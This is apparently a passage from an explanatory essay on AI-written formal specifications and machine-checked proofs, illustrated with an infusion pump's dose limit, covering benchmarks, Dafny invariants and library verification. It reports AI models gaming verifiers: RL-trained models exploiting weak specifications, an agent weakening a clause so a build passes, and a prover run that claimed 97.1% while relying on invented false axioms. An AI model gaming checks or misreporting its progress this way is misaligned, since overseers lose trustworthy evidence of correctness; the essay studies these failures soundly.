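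The same idea works on programs. Ji's thesis on gaps in formal specifications presents a tool called Fast, which alters a program and checks whether the altered version still conforms to the original specification. If it does, the specification may have a gap. Suppose the pump's code is correct and the specification is C. Raising the stop threshold from 4.88 mL to 5.88 mL produces a program that violates C, which makes C look adequate. Changing the program so that its total resets on the hour produces one that satisfies C, which reveals the error. The result depends on which changes a person or tool makes.

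Broken programs can't reveal that a specification is too strong, because such a specification rejects them as well. Detecting this requires correct programs, preferably several that work in different ways. An altered program that passes doesn't always indicate a flaw in the specification. If the change makes the alarm sound in nine seconds instead of ten, the specification should accept it.

### Testing for vacuity

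A statement is vacuous if it holds for a reason unrelated to the system. This can happen when assumptions contradict each other, as with the two data sheets for the pump's sensor, or when an assertion merely repeats a definition.

*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines an AI-written specification in Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches for counterexamples. The specification defines when a system can import a snapshot of data:

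- **Definition:** an import is possible if the policy allows unsigned imports or the snapshot has a signature.
- **Assertion:** if the policy does not allow unsigned imports and the snapshot has no signature, then an import is not possible.

The assertion follows from the definition by elementary logic, so Alloy will never find a counterexample, whether or not the real system checks signatures. A specification for the pump could have the same problem. Suppose a model defines "safe" to mean that the hour's total is at most 4.88 mL or the motor is off, and then asserts that the pump is not safe when the total is above 4.88 mL and the motor is on. That assertion is true of every pump, including one that continually gives overdoses.

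Two automated tests catch most of these problems. The first uses a solver to check that at least one input meets the preconditions and that every such input has at least one output that meets the postconditions. If either condition fails, the specification contradicts itself. The second test deletes the program, or the rules that describe how the system changes state, and tries to prove the assertion again. If the assertion still holds, it did not depend on the deleted part. Neither test would find anything wrong with C or R, because some pumps satisfy these statements and others violate them.

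### Comparing two formalizations

Two people, or two models, can translate the same requirement separately. A solver then searches for a behaviour that one version allows and the other rejects. If one team writes R and another writes C, the solver might return the doses at 9:59 and 10:01, and a nurse can decide whether they should be allowed without reading either formula.

Agreement between the two versions is harder to interpret. Two faithful translations of the hospital's sentence will both allow the pump that delivers nothing. Two models may also make the same wrong guess. Councilman and colleagues asked six language models for a program to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers. The researchers wanted both paths to be on the remote computer. All six models wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer to the remote one,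 possibly because Ansible's copy command does that by default. The wording permits either meaning, but comparing the six programs would not have revealed the ambiguity because they all agreed.

The fullest evidence on how AI-written specifications compare with human-written ones comes from CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems for the Lean proof assistant. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification written by a person. An AI model must write its own specification without seeing the reference, prove the two equivalent, write a program, and prove the program correct. When CLEVER first appeared, the best systems, using earlier models and a ten-minute limit, completed all four steps for one of the 161 problems.

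Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the exercise with three AI agents. The strongest was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. They called a specification valid if it was a defensible reading of the English, and accepted if the agent also proved it equivalent to the reference. Their main results for Claude Code were:

| Measure | Successes | Share |
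|---|---|---|
| Valid specification, all problems | 159 of 161 | 98.8% |
| Valid specification, problems with a sound reference | 78 of 80 | 97.5% |
| Accepted specification, all problems | 67 of 161 | 41.6% |
| Accepted specification, problems with a sound reference | 65 of 80 | 81.3% |
| Valid specification plus a program proved against it, feasible problems | 151 of 157 | 96.2% |
| CLEVER's own end-to-end test, all problems | 59 of 161 | 36.6% |

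The study's two main figures for specifications, 98.8% and 81.3%, differ partly because they have different denominators. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the human-written references and a faulty helper function in one more problem, which left 80 problems with a sound reference. For those 80, Claude Code wrote 78 valid specifications and proved 65 of them equivalent to the reference (81.3% of the 80). The other 13 differed from the reference, but both versions were defensible readings of the same English.

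Most of these differences concerned edge cases in the description, such as whether a function must do anything in particular with an empty list. The researchers asked Claude for every admissible reading of the problems where it had not yet matched the reference. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 proved equivalent to the reference. The English descriptions did not contain the information needed to pick the right one.

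The errors in the references are instructive because people had written the references with care. In 48 of the 80, the author had misused the formal language, most often by writing "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was needed. For the pump, that mistake would turn "if the total exceeds 4.88 mL, the motor is off" into "the total exceeds 4.88 mL and the motor is off", which no useful pump satisfies. Claude made fewer errors, and they were of a different kind. Most were missing constraints, which make a specification weak.

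CLEVER's equivalence test also has a flaw. It treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy pass trivially. Two unrelated specifications of the pump would count as equivalent if each contradicted itself, and Claude proved two empty equivalences of this sort. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each.

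The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of the reported defects, but this does not confirm the 98.8% figure. Fresh instances of the same agent judged whether its specifications were valid, and the researchers inspected those judgements. Such judgements call for caution, because Agarwal and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. The problems are also single functions with short descriptions, which are much simpler to specify than a medical device with a motor and a clock.

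Trying to prove a program correct does not reliably expose a bad specification. On the audit's 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper, Claude noticed the fault during the proof stage in 44 and still completed a proof in 34. It completed proofs most often where the fault made the specification weaker, in 13 of 17 such problems compared with 21 of the other 64. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so a finished proof gives the least assurance when the specification is too weak to rule out incorrect programs.

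### Putting the specification to the user

The remaining checks involve the person who stated the requirement. Back-translation turns the formula into plain language so that she can compare it with what she asked for. It takes little effort and suits people who can't read logic, but English can blur a distinction that is exact in the formula. A model might translate both C and R as "the pump delivers at most 5 mL per hour", and a nurse would approve either one. A model that has seen the original requirement may also just repeat it. It is better to give a separate model only the formula and ask for borderline cases as well as a summary, such as "this allows 5 mL at 9:59 and 5 mL at 10:01". Even a perfect back-translation of R would omit pain relief, and the nurse would have to notice the omission.

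Questions about particular cases avoid some of this. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the user's request.
2. The system looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs.
3. It shows the user one such input with a proposed output, and she answers yes, no or undefined.
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with her answer.

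If a user requests a function that finds the elements shared by two lists, TiCoder might propose a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. By rejecting the test, the user clarifies that each element should appear only once. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, up from 40% without it.

TiCoder asks the user a question only where candidates disagree. If they all copy the file in the wrong direction, it doesn't ask about the direction. Generating enough candidates also takes a lot of computation for larger programs. And the user may not know the answer. For example, it takes a pharmacologist to judge whether a patient who has had 5 mL can safely have 1 mL more after 58 minutes.

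Councilman and colleagues ask the user to approve the specification itself, in a formal language that reads almost like English. Their system, Astrogator, checks Ansible programs. A user who wants a file moved would see a formal query like this:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word "remote" appears twice because the language requires the user to decide the point that the six models guessed wrong. The language hides other details. For example, the package name a program needs to install numpy, a Python library, differs between versions of Linux. The query contains only "numpy", and a knowledge base supplies the right name. If the query included the full package name, the user might approve a wrong one because it looked plausible.

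Once the user has approved the query, a verifier compares it with the AI-written program. Queries are deliberately incomplete, so a program may do more than the query mentions. For example, a program that copies a code repository might first install the software it needs, which is acceptable on some machines but forbidden on others. Astrogator can list these extra steps and assumptions for the user to approve, but the researchers left this out of their evaluation and accepted any program that satisfied the query.

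On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These rates measure only the step from query to program, not how often a user would approve a query that misstates her intent. Councilman and colleagues leave translating her original words into a query to future work. They also doubt that their verifier would suit every language. Ansible's vocabulary of files, users and packages is small enough for a readable query. A query for a pump would need words for time and volume, and "in any hour" would need one meaning that nurses already share.

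### False security

Proving software correct against a wrong specification can do more harm than having no specification, because people may stop looking for faults. Ji calls this false assurance and warns that it can undermine months or years of verification work. In a blog post broadly sympathetic to formal verification, Keles calls autoformalization "a shaky ground".

Automation makes the danger worse in at least two ways. First, an engineer who writes a specification by hand has to decide what happens when the hour changes, and may ask someone. If a model writes it, no one may have considered the question. Second, the same model may also write the code. If it interprets "in any hour" as a clock hour in both places, the proof will succeed even though the specification and the code contain the same error.

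*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. One specification did not match the published standard it was meant to express, which caused a defect in the encoder for FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys. Across the project, standard test data, trials with other software and human review of the specifications caught defects that the proofs had missed.

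The reply to the objection is that a written specification gives critics something specific to criticize. Symbolic Software (2026) searched libcrux, a verified cryptography library by the company Cryspen, for bugs that verification should have prevented, and reports finding three. One was an incorrect formal specification of a decompression step in ML-KEM, another method of agreeing on keys. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time, so its account is partisan. Still, outsiders could name the exact function in the specification that they believed was wrong. If the mistake had been only in the code, they would first have had to work out what the code was meant to do.

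The reply is sound, but a specification's being open to inspection helps only if someone competent inspects it, which is more likely when many people use it. *The Prover Is the Judge* proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable formal specifications alongside their prose, so that each implementer no longer has to translate the standard. The FDA's reference specifications for infusion pumps follow a similar idea. Errors in a shared specification would spread to every product that adopted it, but far more people would have a reason to look for them. A hospital that asks for its own unusual dose limit doesn't have those extra reviewers, so someone there has to work through the cases around ten o'clock.

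## Generating code together with its proof

Suppose the hospital and its engineers have agreed on a clause for the 5 mL limit. Premise 3 is that the code satisfies this clause. Published verification projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, according to Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

AI models can now write many of those lines. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean having a model write code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a given formal specification. They contrast it with vibe coding, where a model writes code from a plain-language description, without a proof.

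### The vericoding loop

Bursuc and colleagues' procedure is typical:

1. A person supplies a file that contains the specification and has gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills the gaps. It may add helper functions and lemmas, which are small theorems that support the main proof.
3. A script searches the model's text for forbidden shortcuts, such as `assume false`, which makes the checker accept anything that follows. It then puts the text into the original file, so the specification stays as it was.
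4. The proof checker runs on the whole file.
5. If the script and the checker find no problem, the task is finished. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The model may change the code as well as the proof between attempts, so it can switch to a simpler algorithm to make the proof easier.

Step 4 depends on the language. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. According to *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025), the verifier translates a program into Boogie, an intermediate language, which generates the proof obligations, and a solver such as Z3 checks them. Verus does a similar job for Rust. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself, and the kernel checks it.

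### A pump function and its proof

The function below decides whether the pump's motor may run. It is written in Dafny-like notation and measures drug volume in units of 0.1 microlitre, so 4.88 mL is 48,800. `Sum(r, n)` is the sum of the first `n` readings in the store `r`. `requires` introduces a precondition, `ensures` introduces a postcondition, and `==>` means "implies".

```
method LimitMotor(r: seq<int>, request: bool) returns (motor: bool)
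  requires |r| == 3600
  ensures  Sum(r, 3600) > 48800 ==> motor == false
{
  var total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < 3600
  {
    total := total + r[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
  if total > 48800 { motor := false; } else { motor := request; }
}
```

The code is correct, but the verifier reports that it could not prove the `ensures` clause. The reason is how it treats loops. It does not run the loop 3,600 times. It checks a single pass that stands for all of them, and afterwards `total` and `i` may have any values that the loop's invariants allow. This loop has no invariants, so the only fact available afterwards is that the loop has stopped, which means that `i` is at least 3,600. For the branch that can start the motor, that leaves this proof obligation:

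```
for all r, total, i and request:
  if    |r| = 3600  and  i ≥ 3600  and  total ≤ 48800
  then  (Sum(r, 3600) > 48800  implies  request = false)
```

The obligation is false. Take a `total` of 0, readings that add up to 50,000, and a request to run the motor. The program can never reach that state, because the loop has just added up the readings, but the file doesn't state that fact anywhere. The repair is to add two invariants:

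```
  while i < 3600
    invariant 0 <= i <= 3600
    invariant total == Sum(r, i)
```

The verifier now has to prove three things about the second invariant:

- **It holds at the start.** Both variables are 0, and the sum of no readings is 0.
- **Each pass preserves it.** If `total` is the sum of the first `i` readings, adding `r[i]` makes it the sum of the first `i + 1`.
- **It is strong enough at the end.** The loop has stopped, so `i` is at least 3,600, and by the first invariant it is at most 3,600. Therefore `total` equals `Sum(r, 3600)`, and the comparison with 48,800 is a comparison with the true sum.

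The first invariant also shows that `r[i]` never reads outside the store. The verifier must also prove that the loop ends. The number of readings left falls by one on each pass, and Dafny can usually find an argument this simple without help.

Longer proofs often need assertions as well. An assertion states a fact that the verifier must prove at one point in the program and can then use in later steps. For example, a model could write `assert total == Sum(r, 3600)` after the loop. If it wrote `assume` instead, the verifier would accept the same fact without proof, so the script in step 3 searches for `assume`.

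The repair didn't change any line that the pump executes. The proof had failed only because the file lacked an argument that the code was correct. A real fault in the code can produce the same message. If the loop ran while `i < 3599`, it would leave out the last reading, and no invariant could make the proof succeed. Dafny can print a counterexample for some failed obligations, but the values may describe a state that the program never reaches, like the `total` of 0 above. A person or the model has to work out whether the fault is in the code or the proof before changing either.

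The clause is also weak, since a body consisting only of `motor := false` would satisfy it. A second clause rules this out:

```
  ensures  Sum(r, 3600) <= 48800 ==> motor == request
```

The version with the loop satisfies both clauses.

### The benchmark of September 2025

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They drew on earlier verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used AI models to translate many of the specifications from one language to another. After quality checks, 10,868 remained for the experiments. Each of nine models had five attempts at each task, or ten for a small set of tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers.

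| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

People usually quote the figures in the right-hand column, which count a task as solved if any of the nine models succeeded, so most tasks had up to 45 attempts. The Lean row excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 41.8%.

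Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between languages. Dafny's integers behave like those in mathematics, while Verus works with Rust's fixed-size numbers, so a Verus proof also has to rule out overflow. Verus would require this for the pump's 16-bit total in the earlier example, whereas `LimitMotor` above avoids the issue by using `int`. For Lean, they note that models had trained mainly on mathematical proofs. A person writing Lean also sees the proof state constantly, while these models saw it only five times per task.

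Longer solutions failed more often, but the length of the specification was only weakly related to success. Bursuc and colleagues added plain-language task descriptions to one set of problems and found no significant gain. The share of problems solved by at least one model fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. A description can suggest an algorithm, but the checker accepts or rejects the result on the specification alone.

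The team also inspected five random successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original, so in roughly a quarter of the inspected successes the model proved something other than what the original problem required. In Dafny, models returned trivial solutions where the specification allowed them. The sample was small and the percentages pool all three languages, so they can't simply be subtracted from the 82%. Still, they are percentages of successes, so a higher success rate would not lower them.

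### Results by late 2026

Results since then cover two tasks. The model either restores the missing invariants and assertions in finished code, given its specification, or writes both the code and the proof. DafnyBench, a collection of 782 human-written Dafny programs, began as a test of restoring these annotations. The best result on it rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in Bursuc and colleagues' tests.

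Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, reached 92.7% with a more elaborate loop. One model proposes a complete file. Fixed checks then confirm that the specification is intact and look for shortcuts, Dafny verifies the file, and a second model looks for tricks that the fixed checks miss. After each of up to 20 attempts, a model also updates a short list of lessons for the next one. The same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed 68.5% in a single attempt without the loop, and most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. (Breen and colleagues give 86.2% as the strongest earlier result, which overlooks the 89%.)

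Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny to test the writing of code and proof together. AxDafny solved 56.4% of them, including 75% of the easy ones and 28% of the hard ones. GPT-5.5 on its own solved 11.6%, but it had only one attempt, so the difference is weak evidence that the rest of AxDafny's design helps.

Breen and colleagues also ran AxDafny's verified programs against the competition's own tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The slow translation from Dafny to Python was part of the cause. The models had also chosen algorithms that were easy to prove correct but slow to run, which the specifications allowed because they didn't mention speed. In the pump, a verified `LimitMotor` that took two seconds to finish would miss its once-a-second check.

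Other researchers use the verifier to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Tan trained open-source models this way on Dafny tasks, and the verification score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. However, the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the two sets of tasks differ, the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't show exactly how much the weak specifications inflated the first score. Still, the result shows that the errors Bursuc and colleagues found by inspection get worse when training rewards every accepted proof.

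Tan also tried a search method in Lean that breaks a proof into smaller goals, attempts each one and revises those that fail. With the same underlying model, the pass rate on a small pilot set rose from 46.2% with ordinary error-by-error repair to 69.2% with this method. On a larger set, the method solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

A pass-or-fail score has another drawback in training. The usual method compares several attempts at the same task, and if all of them fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give credit for partial proofs. They sort obligations into postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as staying inside an array), loop invariants and termination. For each category c, N is the number of obligations that the task requires, e is the number that failed,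 and w is a weight:

```
r_c   = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c
Ω     = (sum of w_c · r_c) / (sum of w_c)
score = Ω − 1 if the specification changed
          − 3 if the proof assumes what it should establish
          + 2 if the program verifies honestly
```

An attempt that proves one of the pump's two `ensures` clauses would get half the credit for postconditions. An honest complete proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial one between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores at most 0. One that assumes its conclusion scores at most −2, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. Because N is fixed before the model starts, the model can't earn credit by adding an easy invariant such as `true`.

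Trained with this score, an open model with 35 billion parameters improved from 66.1% to 93.5% at writing code and proof on DafnyBench tasks outside its training set. Trained with a pass-or-fail score under otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.6% without this training. Ma and colleagues saved several versions of their model and reported the one that scored best on the test tasks, so their own figures are somewhat flattering.

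Their other benchmark, SWE-Proof, starts from bug reports in real Python projects. The trained model solved every test task and Opus 4.7 solved 97.3%, but the proofs cover small separate programs that capture the behaviour each fix should have, not the project's own code. Ma and colleagues then asked their model to repair the project as well. In the training run that produced the best repairs, up to 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's tests, and up to 88.1% of the separate programs passed verification.

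Acceptance rates can also be high because there was hardly anything to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them to Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. The system's prompt had stated the expected results as tests, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny therefore mostly had to prove that each program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, although that criterion also excludes some meaningful postconditions.

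Vempaty and colleagues require such a reference in their system, where a model also writes the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the system's verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 14.8% failed on another. The second benchmark has 687 problems from VeriContest, and only 7.79% of attempts on it succeeded from start to finish.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Best result |
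|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof only | 95.4% (Opus 4.7, in Ma and colleagues' tests) |
| DafnyBench | Code and proof | 97.6% (Opus 4.7) |
| SWE-Proof | Code and proof | 100% (Ma and colleagues' trained model) |
| Breen and colleagues' competition problems | Code and proof | 56.4%; 28% on hard problems |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | Specification, code and proof | 7.79% (Vempaty and colleagues' system) |

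Scores on DafnyBench and the code-and-proof task of SWE-Proof are now so close to their ceilings that they no longer distinguish the best models. Some of the DafnyBench score may come from memorization, since its programs include code from public GitHub repositories. Scores on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, have also risen quickly. In September 2025, the nine models together solved 8.1% of its tasks. In the 2026 audit, Claude Code completed nearly all the feasible ones, working from its own specifications.

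A model's skill in Dafny carries over only partly to other languages. On HumanEval problems, Ma and colleagues' Dafny-trained model scored 92.4% in Dafny and 36.6% in Verus.

### From single functions to whole programs

Most of these tasks involve one function or a few. In larger programs, functions call one another, so the proof of one can depend on what others guarantee. Dafny verifies each function separately. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) explains that only a method's preconditions and postconditions, which form its contract, matter outside it. Verification can then scale, because changing the body of a function doesn't affect its callers' proofs as long as its contract stays the same. But the contract has to include every fact the callers need.

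The pump's store of readings shows how this can go wrong. A second function drops the oldest reading and adds the newest:

```
method AddReading(r: seq<int>, x: int) returns (s: seq<int>)
  requires |r| == 3600
  ensures  |s| > 0 && s[|s| - 1] == x
{ s := r[1..] + [x]; }
```

The function is correct and the verifier accepts it. But verification fails when the main program passes the new store to `LimitMotor`, which requires exactly 3,600 readings, because the contract of `AddReading` guarantees only that the last one is `x`. The body of `AddReading` produces the right length, but a caller's proof can use only the contract.

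Adding `|s| == 3600` to the postcondition makes the whole program verify, but the contract is still too weak. A version of `AddReading` that returned 3,599 zeros followed by `x` would also satisfy it, so `LimitMotor` could verify and still add up the wrong numbers. The pump needs the contract `s == r[1..] + [x]`.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, built a benchmark around this problem. It has 400 Dafny programs of two to five functions. In 300 of them the functions form a chain, each passing its output to the next, and the other 100 have more complicated patterns of calls. Xu and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes how they made the chains:

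1. They combined Python functions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, choosing ones with complicated branches and loops.
2. They discarded combinations with incompatible types or failed tests.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the rest into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of correction. Of 1,200 programs, 564 verified, and the researchers kept 300.
4. They deleted the contracts and left the code in place. The model under test had to write the contracts again so that the whole program verified.

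On the chains, the strongest model succeeded on 2% of programs within eight attempts, and most models stayed below 1%. On earlier single-function benchmarks, models verified more than 58%. (The preprint had given 7% for its best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also gave an average of 3.69%, although the results in its own table average about 1.3%.)

In the preprint, Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures by cause. In 39.2%, the functions' contracts did not fit together. For example, one program summed the digits of a number, but the model omitted the postcondition that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative input, so the proof of the whole program failed although both functions were correct. Another 21.7% had annotations that contradicted the code, and in 14.1% the proof did not carry over from one step of a loop or recursion to the next.

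Later evidence makes it hard to maintain the preprint's conclusion that the architecture of current models was to blame and that more attempts or better training would not help much. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 43 Lean projects adapted from real software, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed both the code and the proofs for 27 projects, within 90 minutes each. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 and was often still writing proofs when time ran out. The two benchmarks test different tasks, since Ye and colleagues supplied the specifications, while Xu and colleagues made models reconstruct them. Even so, the agents in *Vero* had to invent many connecting facts themselves.

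GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications. A project has 63 on average, so if the proofs succeeded or failed independently, the chance of finishing an average project would be about one in 5,000. It actually completed 27 of 43 projects, which shows that the failures cluster. Ye and colleagues found that a project's unproved specifications tended to depend on the same few missing invariants. In the pump, one missing fact about the store could block the proofs of the dose limit, the usage display and the alarm.

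Agents that finished a project had usually built a shared library of lemmas. In 80 of 82 completed runs, at least one lemma supported two or more specifications. Specifications that needed no helper lemma passed 83.9% of the time in other runs, compared with 50.6% for those that needed a chain of four or more. Freedom to choose the code also helped in a few cases. In five runs, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved all 250 specifications. The same agents had proved 201 with the original algorithm.

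Proofs seem easier for agents when the code already exists. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains 849 proof tasks from Rust systems, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of them. On 460 tasks without ready-made lemmas, it completed 87%, at an average cost of $52 and about half an hour per task. Each task is one proof within a finished system, so the result doesn't show that an agent could design the system's contracts.

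### Repairing proofs after a change

Code changes after its proof is complete, and the amount of proof that must change with it varies widely. If the hospital lowers the dose limit, the threshold changes in the clauses and the code, but the old proof still works because the loop invariants don't include the threshold.

Changing the algorithm takes more proof work. Adding up 3,600 readings every second is wasteful, so a programmer might instead keep a running total, adding the newest reading and subtracting the one that drops out. The clauses can stay the same, but the loop disappears along with its invariants. The proof now requires that the stored total equal the sum of the stored readings between calls. Every function that changes the total or the readings must preserve this equality, including the one that restarts the pump after a battery change. Ye and colleagues saw the same effect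 in the harder projects, where agents rewrote one piece of code and broke proofs or builds elsewhere.

A proof can also fail when the program hasn't changed. Solvers search under a time limit, and a new solver version may search in a different order and time out on an obligation that the old version proved. The code is as correct as before, and adding an assertion may be enough to repair the proof.

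AI models should be good at much of this work, since DafnyBench tests them on restoring missing annotations. It is still unknown whether they can maintain a large proof through years of changes, and Ye and colleagues say their benchmark leaves out maintenance. People also have a legitimate reason to edit the specification during maintenance, so a rule that forbids every change to it no longer works. If an agent can't prove the running total correct, it could make the error message go away by weakening the clause, and a reviewer who sees only that the build passes would miss the change. Someone who understands the dose limit should approve any change to the clauses, even if nobody reads the new proof.

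## Proofs about real libraries and systems

Unlike benchmark tasks, most real software has never had a specification. Until recently few people wanted one, because the proofs took so much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in the Rocq proof assistant, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, and that the proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

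AI models have since written much larger proofs, some about software in everyday use. Some teams took the statements to be proved from existing tests, others took them from published mathematics, a standard or an older program, and others had engineers write them. The source of these statements largely determines how valuable the finished proof is.

### Existing tests

Fuzzing tests a library by giving it huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Someone first writes an entry point, a short function that passes a string of bytes to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. Each entry point amounts to a rough specification that the library should not crash on any string of bytes.

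Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a formal methods firm, turned these tests into proofs. The main change is in how many inputs the statement covers:

```
fuzz test:  for each input tried,           the program exits normally
proof:      for every input under 64 MB,    the program exits normally
```

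EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines a normal exit as one without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the specifications and proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and that Rocq checked them. The average is nearly 1.5 million lines per library, which is more than anyone will read. A reviewer would instead look at the entry points and the definition of a normal exit, which people can read.

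The proofs cover compiled machine code for RISC-V processors, so they would also expose a fault introduced by the compiler. But most phones and servers use Arm or x86 processors, whose machine code these proofs don't cover. According to RBC-Ukraine, the proofs are also limited to single-threaded, statically linked programs (every library they need is inside the program file), and they use a model of Linux rather than Linux itself.

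Trying to prove a property that was false could expose a bug. RBC-Ukraine, reporting second-hand, mentions a counter that could fall below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory during decompression. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary fuzzing was unlikely to find it. Claude also fixed bugs and proved the corrected code, but users benefit only once they install it.

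This source has an advantage because developers had written the entry points for another purpose before any model tried to prove anything about them. Almost everyone would also agree that a library shouldn't crash, but this property is weak. A decompressor that always returned an empty file would satisfy it, unless the entry point also compared the result with the original. The proof also doesn't cover library code that no entry point reaches. For the infusion pump, a proof of this kind would show that the software never crashes, but not that it delivers a safe dose.

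### Published mathematics

Cryptographic code often has a much stronger specification available, because it carries out operations that mathematicians have defined exactly. One example is curve25519-dalek, a library in the Rust language that the messaging app Signal uses. It does arithmetic on numbers modulo a large prime p. These numbers are too big for a processor register, so the code stores each one in several pieces. Addition is correct if the pieces always represent the right number:

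```
value(add(a, b)) = (value(a) + value(b)) mod p
```

The right-hand side is ordinary arithmetic, and nobody has to ask a user whether that is what she meant.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a new proof of a library that provides arithmetic the Signal protocol relies on. Producing the proof with Claude Fable 5 and the Verus verifier took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in model fees. The library's original developers reported that three people needed five months to verify it. The new proof does not cover the Signal protocol itself, although Inc. Russia reported it as a proof of the protocol in half a day for under $500.

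The comparison with five months is also inexact. Sun and colleagues gave their system, CryptoProver, the contracts of the library's public functions, so it did not have to decide what the library should guarantee. They also gave it a trusted collection of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. CryptoProver had to find the internal contracts and proofs that connect this collection to the public contracts.

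The 11.4 hours also exclude a failed attempt by an earlier version, which worked for 52.2 hours, at a cost of $1,452, on a copy of the verified library with its proofs removed. It reported that it had proved 97.1% of the obligations. A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the model had invented, and all but one of those axioms were false for some inputs. Another five proofs worked locally but broke proofs in other modules. The prompt had forbidden both, but no program enforced this. The only rule a program enforced was that the specification must not change, and it held through all 451 rounds.

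CryptoProver now applies eight mechanical checks. They reject new axioms, re-verify every file the agent has edited, and stop it from reading the original proof in the project's history. They can't show whether the model had seen that proof during training. A second result avoids this problem because the library, RustCrypto's chacha20, had no earlier proof. CryptoProver verified the library's encryption code against a specification that people wrote from the internet standard RFC 8439. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions, which use special processor instructions.

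Google DeepMind has separately worked on libsignal, the library that contains Signal's encryption. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the project, AlphaProof Code, which proved properties of the compiled Arm program. AI agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the cryptography and another 5.3 million to connect the mathematics to the program's instructions. People and agents drafted the specifications together, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. The value of the proof therefore depends heavily on how well people checked the drafts. The proof concerns the cryptographic engine, and spyware on a phone can still read messages off the screen, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that Signal is safe.

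### Partial specifications of mathematical code

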